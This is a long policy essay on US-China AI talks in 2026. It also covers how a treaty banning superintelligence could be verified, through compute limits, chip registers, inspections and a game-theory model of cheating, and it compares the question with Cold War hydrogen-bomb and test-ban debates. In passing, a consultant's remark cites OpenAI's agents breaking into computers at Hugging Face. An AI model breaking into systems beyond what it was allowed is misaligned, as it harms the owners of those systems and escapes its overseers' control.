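The American name, Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading because the talks are about AI in general, not a negotiation over systems that outperform humans at everything. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence," and his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence." The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

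Bessent, who had objected to the Chinese scholars in April, became the dialogue's main American advocate. In a speech in New York in November, he said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Each side could also promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plan contained no commitment to slow AI development.

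Even a warning channel would take a lot of work to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other, and assign technical staff. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. As of 17 November, the talks were still due, and public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

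Trump and Xi met again two days later in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own.

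That would be broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government put the broader limit in a written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported, and Bessent did not define a "major" action. An American official's account of what Xi accepted in private is weaker evidence than a text Beijing has published. The limit would also be easy to accept, since few governments want a machine to start a war without their approval, and both armies could keep making their AI as capable as they liked.

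Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," and that he opposed any rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be about as much as current relations allow. He said the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. His reasoning fits the calculations of Roussel and colleagues, in which the country that is behind has more to lose by pausing. He did think talks could help both governments understand the risks.

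Xi also had a motive for friendliness unrelated to the risk of losing control of AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that China urgently needed to stop further export controls. A leader who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have said the same things in Shenzhen to protect China's supply of chips.

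### Plans, laboratories and the army

The case that China would refuse limits begins with its stated ambitions. In 2017 its State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Hannas and Chang, who had both managed the collection of open Chinese scientific sources for the CIA and worked mainly from documents in Chinese, relied on that plan when they addressed one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums on 6 December 2023. *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (Hannas and Chang, 2023) says that China's government wanted to surpass the United States in every aspect of AI and had embraced artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks), and that China's leading scientists wanted to give such systems Chinese values. Hannas and Chang concluded that letting China get there first was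 at least as dangerous as the safety problem.

They also warned senators not to count on the American lead. They said China was following quickly, could copy or steal what it lacked, and could win by applying AI widely even without the best models. It was also funding research into general AI that learns from small amounts of data, which few Western analysts were watching.

Their warning about fast following has held up well. Clark and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only six or seven months in 2025 and 2026. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model led by just 2.7 per cent in one popular set of ratings in March 2026. Reports of smuggled chips and distillation support what they said about copying. The small-data research has mattered less so far, since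 the Chinese systems that caught up, such as DeepSeek's, are large language models like their American rivals.

None of this shows how China would respond to an offer. A country can want to lead in AI and still agree that nobody should build superintelligence, and Beall recommended roughly that combination to Congress. The 2017 plan also calls for AI laws, ethical standards and safety assessments. Hannas and Chang said that Washington lacked the information to judge whether it was moving too fast or too slowly. They asked for a national centre to follow Chinese research through open sources, partly to keep America from running "faster than needed." They estimated that fewer than 100 Americans had the language and technical skills for this work, while China had about 100,000 people monitoring foreign science.

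Chinese companies have said openly that they want to build general AI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference that general AI was a certainty and only a step towards superintelligence. Hannas and Chang's research centre had counted ten major Chinese efforts to reach general AI with large language models by July 2022. Such company statements reveal about as much about Beijing's position as Sam Altman's or Dario Amodei's do about Washington's. They show that a ban would deny powerful companies something they want, but Beijing has overruled its technology companies before.

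Military uses are a more serious obstacle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. An army that values AI for its speed has a reason to resist any rule that makes it wait for a human decision. Liao supported the Shenzhen understanding because commanders under pressure might otherwise come to depend on a machine's recommendations. He thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

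A ban on superintelligence could leave current military systems alone. But if Chinese generals expect ever faster planning tools to decide a war over Taiwan, they will want to know which tools the ban covers. What Alfour calls precursors to superintelligence would probably include some of them.

### How Washington looks from Beijing

An analyst in Beijing advising Xi on whether the United States would ever accept a ban would start with Trump's rejection of limits. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi was asking for coordination on safety. The analyst would also note that Bessent, in the television interview in which he announced the military understanding, said that America "must stay ahead" and that "there's no turning back on this," according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Bessent called American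 laboratories the country's shield against foreign AI.

She could add that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and that in October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The new chip rules came out the week of the summit. American policy also changes with elections. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, and he has two years left, so she might doubt that his successor would honour any promise he made.

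The analyst would find some evidence that America would accept limits. In May, Sanders asked Trump and Xi to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called in November for a ban and an urgent pause. But if the analyst told Xi that America was therefore ready to stop, she would be making the same mistake as an American who treats Zeng's remarks as Chinese policy.

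Each government can thus point to the other's chips, armies and speeches as proof that restraint would be foolish. We would expect this if both were determined to win, but also if they were in an assurance game, where each prefers mutual restraint but neither trusts the other. The race alone therefore can't show which of these situations the two countries are in.

### Acts that would count as evidence

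The best evidence that China is willing to accept limits would be actions that a government intending to keep racing would avoid. China could extend its AI rules to systems that companies never release, for example by making laboratories report their largest training runs or by forbidding AI to run its own research. Such rules would slow Chinese developers, and a desire to censor would not explain them. Beijing could also use the incident channel to warn Washington about an accident with a Chinese model before anyone abroad had noticed it.

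It would also be informative if China stated its terms. Suppose Chinese officials said they would accept a ban in return for an end to chip controls and the same inspections in California as in Hangzhou. Washington might find these terms unacceptable, but it would have learned that China had not ruled out a ban.

A Chinese state programme with the declared aim of building superintelligence would be strong evidence that China would refuse limits. So would China's silence on the incident channel after a serious accident that later became public. The clearest sign would be if China rejected, without a counter-offer, a ban that bound both countries equally and let each check on the other. Rejecting a deal that kept America permanently ahead would show much less, since Washington would reject the same deal if the positions were reversed.

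Only the United States can run that last test, because it requires making China an offer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Any offer made there would have to give each side a way to check whether the other was cheating.

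## Whether cheating on an agreement could be detected in time

A government that signed a ban on superintelligence could still try to build it in secret. To detect this, inspectors would need to know where the country's AI chips are, what the chips are running, and how much computing has gone into each new model. They would also need to discover the violation early enough for other governments to respond.

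In November 2025, MIRI, Bourgon's institute, published the most detailed public plan, a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the tools such a treaty could use. Scher and Thiergart both worked at MIRI, and Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two documents are not independent evidence that verification is feasible.

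### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers would have to show their training code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ would apply to further training of existing models, since many are already public and nobody can recall them.

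These limits are strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the maximum. MIRI's drafters chose a low number because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and they describe all their thresholds as guesses. A limit that inspectors can measure partly answers Guilmain's complaint about banning something nobody can define. It would also restrict harmless models, so the draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

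A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would run the inspections. Each country would also use its own spies and satellites, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries.

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The drafters say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, but that would be weak grounds for abandoning the treaty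 or attacking a data centre.

### Finding the chips

The size of a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast the chips are and how long they run. An inspector who knows where all the chips are can therefore work out the largest training run anyone could have carried out.

Under MIRI's draft, owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a facility open to inspection. They could still own the chips and use them to run existing AI models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

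Governments would check these declarations against manufacturers' sales records. Satellites can spot the substations and waste heat of a large data centre. Inspectors could visit other sites that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. Researchers, builders and cooling technicians could report hidden sites, and other countries would offer them asylum.

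The table gives the drafters' own ratings of how much each method would help one country check on another.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Satellites | Electricity monitoring | Sales records and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Little use | Very useful |
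| 100 | 4 months | Little use | Little use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Little use | Little use | Very useful |

Leahy and Miotti were right that the largest data centres are hard to hide. Lord Markham's worry about hidden development makes more sense for a cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites could easily miss and could exceed the limit in under two weeks. Inspectors would rely mainly on documents and on people willing to talk to find one that small. A government that controls its press and courts can falsify the documents and frighten the people, so these methods would probably work better in California than in China.

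The timetable also looks optimistic. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, but according to the drafters' own appendix, the search for the smallest clusters is expected to take about two years.

### Checking what the chips are running

A declared data centre might use its chips to answer users' questions, which the treaty allows, or to train a prohibited model. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample to check the log. If the log accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a prohibited training run.

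In a large data centre, the log would have to be almost complete to rule out an illegal run. MIRI's figures imply that 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 4 per cent of a month, and 100,000 could do it in 0.4 per cent of a month. Inspectors who had verified 95 per cent of a month's work at the smaller centre could therefore still have missed an illegal run.

Slowing the connections between chips might be simpler. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chatbot's questions and answers are only text, so slower connections would hinder training more than chatbot use. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But a group of 128 H100s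 could still reach MIRI's limit in about three months, so a treaty with that limit would need smaller groups or some accounting as well.

### Tools that exist and tools that need years

Governments could start with low-tech methods almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a register of chips and their owners would take less than a year to set up. Inspectors already know how to count equipment, seal it and monitor it with cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. The obstacle is political, because a country would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

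More discreet methods need better hardware. A chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart thought chips that could resist a determined government were at least two years away.

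The survey described a more promising option, which was to put existing chips in tamper-proof cases with a second, secure processor that checks what the main chip is doing. It estimated that development would take one to two years, and making and fitting the devices about another year. Most of the mechanisms it covered needed years of research.

As of November 2025, MIRI's drafters knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected them to take two to five years. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on inspectors inside data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft would require the owner to switch those chips off.

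### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Improvements in algorithms are the most serious technical threat to compute limits. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The treaty would not monitor a training run of that size, and 16 H100s could finish it in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

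The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but if it kept lowering them it would eventually have to monitor home computers. The drafters consider this wrong even if it is possible. They therefore want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

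Such a ban could slow progress considerably, because most researchers obey the law and like to publish. Enforcing it against a government would be much harder. The drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

The plan is also becoming outdated. It said inspectors could concentrate on training because, as of August 2025, running existing models did not seem to help much in creating superintelligence. Thirteen months later, Kokotajlo told senators that AI was writing almost all the code at the leading companies. If models can do AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people ask the models to do in otherwise legal data centres. The plan had warned that delay could make verification harder or even impossible.

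The chips already in circulation are another weakness. MIRI's drafters think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project that gathered 10,000 of them would need more than three years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, but with 100,000 it would need about four months. Starting from an existing model could save some of that time.

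Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could reliably find such projects by looking for secret data centres. They preferred to track each new chip from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones. Tracking would miss older chips that their owners never declared, but those chips are useful for only a few years. Hidden chips should therefore become less of a problem over the life of a treaty, provided inspectors keep control of new production, but better algorithms should make cheating a growing concern.

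### What inspectors would learn

Inspection could also expose secrets. Under MIRI's draft, an American company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to let Chinese inspectors review its code and data. The inspectors could not take storage devices away, but they could remember what they read. Military and intelligence agencies also have data centres. The draft allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, so a government that wanted to cheat would choose one of those.

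Limits on connection speed reveal little, which is a good reason to prefer them. Rerunning jobs reveals more unless it is done on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call building such computers "a tall order." Secure processors could eventually confirm that a chip was following the rules without disclosing anything else.

None of this would hide the locations of the data centres. MIRI's drafters see concentrating chips as an advantage because it makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. A Chinese general might reasonably regard a register of those locations as a list of targets for an attack.

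### After a violation

Under the draft, an accused country must acknowledge the accusation within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips, or call for sanctions. But if a finding also requires consensus, the council could not find China in violation without China's vote.

The most serious threat is in Article XII, which would let a country with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre without asking the council first. Any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits would count as such an attempt. The country would have to try sanctions and diplomacy first if there was time, and the council would review the action afterwards. The parties would promise not to treat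 a proportionate attack as aggression, but a nuclear-armed government might well retaliate anyway.

A country could also cheat openly. The draft lets countries keep their chips, so one that expelled the inspectors could start a large training run at once. To leave legally, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment before withdrawing. The drafters accept that destroying all the chips would be safer, because rebuilding the industry could take a decade or more, but they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

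### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

The time available to respond depends on how fast a cheating country could advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower does its own research and also copies the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. Both figures are assumptions from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group.

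If both countries pause but keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months, a follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that waits two years has 16 times as much compute and needs 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries is the same in both cases, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the project and restart its own.

In Gan's main example each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both get 1.0. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret project, and w the number of months available. The chance of escaping detection is then e^(−mw), and a cheat can expect

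1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw).

Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement, which is worth 2.5, if the chance of escaping detection is 68 per cent or less. A 32 per cent chance of getting caught is therefore enough to deter a government that reasons this way, but a government that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three.

The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more intensive monitoring must be to keep the chance of detection at 32 per cent. Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27 times its intensity, m. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will pay for m above 0.056. At that level, a 32 per cent chance of detection requires a response time of at least 6.9 months, and the honest country has less than that after 18.9 months of the pause.

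| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Payoff from the agreement after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

At 24 months, enough monitoring is still technically possible, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8 of the 36-month pause in the example, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. A verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because the pause would then be worth more to them.

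The agreement is also harder to sustain between countries with similar amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to start unless monitoring became cheaper. America's large advantage in compute would therefore make a pause easier to police.

Gan warns that the payoffs and costs are illustrative and that the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The result also depends on the assumption that the leader suffers a serious loss when a cheating follower catches up. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start of the pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI that surpasses all human experts first. The follower therefore gains something important only if it can use its temporary lead.

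The general point that a violation becomes more dangerous over time if chips keep accumulating during a pause is more reliable than the dates. As a possible remedy, MIRI's draft would let its council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year. In Gan's model, the time to respond would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, but secret improvements in algorithms, which the model leaves out, could still shorten it.

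### When the threat to race again is not believable

Detection deters cheating in Gan's game only because the honest country will respond by restarting its own programme. In the main example it prefers to restart, because racing has a payoff of 1.0 and waiting has a payoff of 0.6. But those payoffs hold only if a race is less dangerous than in the AI Futures Project scenario, which gives a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and is the basis for the rest of Gan's model.

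At that level of risk, the leader would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. A follower that understood this could cheat without fearing the response, however good the inspectors were. Safety research during the pause would slowly make a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to race in response to cheating would become believable after about six months. The agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

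In Gan's game, the honest country can respond to cheating only by resuming the race. This is a problem for the people who most want a ban, because the more dangerous they believe a race to be, the less anyone will believe that they would resume it. MIRI's draft agreement relies instead on sanctions, sabotage and military force, which do not require the honest country to build anything dangerous but could start a war.

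The drafters also mention an option they left out of the treaty text. Chinese and American officials could install switches in each other's data centres that let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. Another version would use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licence. Either would let a government respond to a violation within hours without firing a missile, provided the other side had not found a way to disable the switch.

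## How the same argument fared over nuclear and biological weapons

No government has yet used such methods to police a limit on AI, but American officials argued over similar questions about weapons during the Cold War. In 1949 they debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb, in 1963 whether to ratify a treaty against nuclear tests, and in 1969 whether to keep biological weapons. Each time, some said that the Soviet Union would carry on whatever the United States promised. Historians now know a good deal about what the Soviet Union did next, so we can check these predictions.

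### A pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The physicist Edward Teller and several allies wanted the United States to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the superbomb or the Super. It would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei and could be 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its committee of scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out programme. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee.

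The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members who attended its meeting supported the programme. They objected because the bomb's power had no upper limit and because using it would mean killing vast numbers of civilians.

They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment never to build the superbomb. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

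The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted President Harry Truman to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop such weapons. They did not ask for inspectors. Nobody could be confident that a design worked without a test explosion, and they thought it highly probable that other countries could detect work advanced enough to lead to one. The committee described their commitment as conditional on the Soviet response, but Fermi and Rabi did not say what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused.

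Neither group wanted to disarm. In the same report, they called for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more nuclear material.

The commissioners then split three to two. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed building the bomb at that time. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean replied that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly." He and Lewis Strauss wanted Truman to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed.

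On 3 November, Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, suggested a pause of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary," according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949). The United States would use the time to seek an agreement, then go ahead if it could not get one. Each country might station four observers in the other. If the Soviets objected to observers, Acheson was willing to do without them, on the theory that nobody could finish the bomb that quickly. A short pause, more clearly than a permanent pledge, would have limited how much the United States could lose if the Soviets cheated.

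### Senator McMahon's objection

Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a long letter to Truman (*Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*), he accused the superbomb's opponents of contradicting themselves. He asked why they singled it out if it would add little to the weapons America already had. If it was as destructive as they feared, he argued, it would surely be decisive in a war. He calculated that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to match one superbomb that destroyed 1,000 square miles.

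McMahon was scathing about Fermi and Rabi's proposal. The United States had argued since 1946 that only strict international control could make the world safe from atomic weapons, and he objected that its own advisers would now settle for "a mere paper pledge." He argued that the Soviets could make tritium, the rare form of hydrogen that scientists expected to need for the bomb, in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find. He also doubted that early warning would help, because the United States would still lose the race if it was far behind when it learned that Russia was close to success. He warned that if Russia got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain."

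The military agreed with him. On 23 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that an American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere," and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have it. Two days later, Strauss (1949) advised the president in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that it would be unwise to unilaterally give up a weapon that an enemy might possess.

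McMahon's charge of inconsistency is a good one, and the committee never fully answered it. But a new weapon can be far more dangerous to humanity than existing ones and still add little to the strength of a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities. McMahon himself noted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and that his opponents thought ordinary atomic bombs could destroy both.

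McMahon still supported international control of the bomb. He wanted Truman to tell the United Nations that both countries could build it, and to use people's horror of it to press the Kremlin into agreeing. Congressman Seth Moulton took a similar position at the House hearing in 2025, when he said that America should get ahead in AI and then negotiate.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). He never put the pledge Fermi and Rabi had proposed to Moscow.

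### Whether the pledge could have held

McMahon was right that the Soviets were already working on the hydrogen bomb. In September 1945, according to Goncharov's historical account, a Soviet physicist suggested to Igor Kurchatov, who led the atomic project, that an atomic explosion might set off fusion. The physicist Igor Tamm formed a group to study the hydrogen bomb in 1948, and his student Andrei Sakharov joined it, according to the American Institute of Physics's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

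But they were partly reacting to the United States. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that the spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on such detailed information about the American work that Soviet leaders concluded the effort was intensive and ordered more of their own scientists to work on the problem. In fact, the American project had a low priority at the time. So Soviet fear of a rival helped start the race, although a pledge without inspectors would probably not have removed that fear.

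The table shows the main tests that followed, with approximate yields. A kiloton is the explosive energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

| Date | Country | Device | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first superbomb | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, which used only fission | 500 kilotons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4, partly powered by fusion | A few hundred kilotons |
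| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a superbomb that aircraft could carry once adapted | 15 megatons |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | The first Soviet superbomb | A few megatons |

Both sides of the American debate misjudged how long the Soviets would need to build a superbomb, which took them six years. Oppenheimer's group thought it might take more than a decade, and McMahon warned that Stalin might have one within two or three years.

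In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist and former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored his example. In his scenario, the United States still builds King, and Joe 4 only matches it. The Americans see at once that Joe 4 used fusion and begin a crash programme. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test a superbomb in November 1955 and the Americans test theirs between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would have mattered little, because turning a successful test into a large stock of bombs takes much longer.

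York thought the Soviets would more likely have needed until 1957 or 1958. Without the Mike test, they would not have known that a much better design existed or had its fallout to study for clues. He put the chance of avoiding the superbomb altogether at much less than even, but thought the possible gain justified the small risk.

Sakharov, who became one of the main Soviet designers of the bomb, was more pessimistic about the pledge. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or weakness, and would have pressed on either way. This is strong evidence that a pledge would have failed at least until Stalin died in March 1953.

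York and Sakharov can both be right. The Soviets would probably have kept working on the hydrogen bomb, as McMahon predicted, but the catastrophe he thought would follow was unlikely as long as the United States kept its atomic bombs and watched for tests. York's calculation benefits from hindsight. In 1949 nobody could know how quickly either country would find a workable design, and American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years.

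In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer suggested postponing the Mike test. Its members argued that a success would prove a hydrogen bomb was possible and make the Soviets try harder to build one. An agreement not to test would have been much easier to check than a promise not to do research, since each country could detect the other's explosions. The United States went ahead with the test, and 11 years passed before the two governments agreed to any limit on testing.

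### A rival that had just resumed testing

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In July 1961 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that he was ending the moratorium. Sakharov was the only person there who openly objected, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Soviet tests resumed on 1 September, and on 30 October the Soviets exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

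Khrushchev broke no treaty, because the moratorium was informal and President Dwight Eisenhower had already declared the United States free to resume testing. But the Soviets had evidently prepared a large series of tests while their diplomats were still negotiating. Anyone arguing that Moscow could not be trusted with a test ban now had a recent example.

The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had urged President John F. Kennedy to test in the atmosphere. He argued in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to President Kennedy* that American security depended on superiority in nuclear weapons and that "self-imposed restrictions" on testing were a handicap.

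Senators worried about what the negotiators might concede even before there was a treaty. In early 1963 a U.S. Senate committee questioned Secretary of State Dean Rusk because members of Congress and the press doubted that the American proposals were safe.

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He could begin this restraint before any treaty was signed because he would know if the Soviets resumed testing. Negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July.

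The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*, Realtime1960s' repost of news from the time, explains that the treaty still allows underground tests because the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not let international inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The American and Soviet governments therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from outside.

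### Teller and McNamara before the Senate

Three congressional committees held joint hearings on the treaty between 12 and 27 August. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, appealed to American strength rather than asking the senators to trust Khrushchev. He told them on 13 August that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior," with tens of thousands of warheads, and that the treaty would help preserve this lead (Realtime1960s, *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*).

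Time reported that Rusk and the director of the CIA also supported the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, supported it too. He had missed the 1949 meeting on the hydrogen bomb because he was in Europe.

Teller opposed the test ban treaty, telling the senators that the United States needed atmospheric tests to learn how to defend itself against missiles and that the Soviets might have gained important knowledge from their recent series. If he was right, a ban would preserve a Soviet advantage even if the Soviets fully complied. In the floor debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator defending the treaty replied that "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller" and that every other witness before the committee thought its advantages outweighed its risks.

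The military was less united than the public hearings made it look. General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, told a different subcommittee behind closed doors that he disagreed with the treaty, Time's *Defense* reported.

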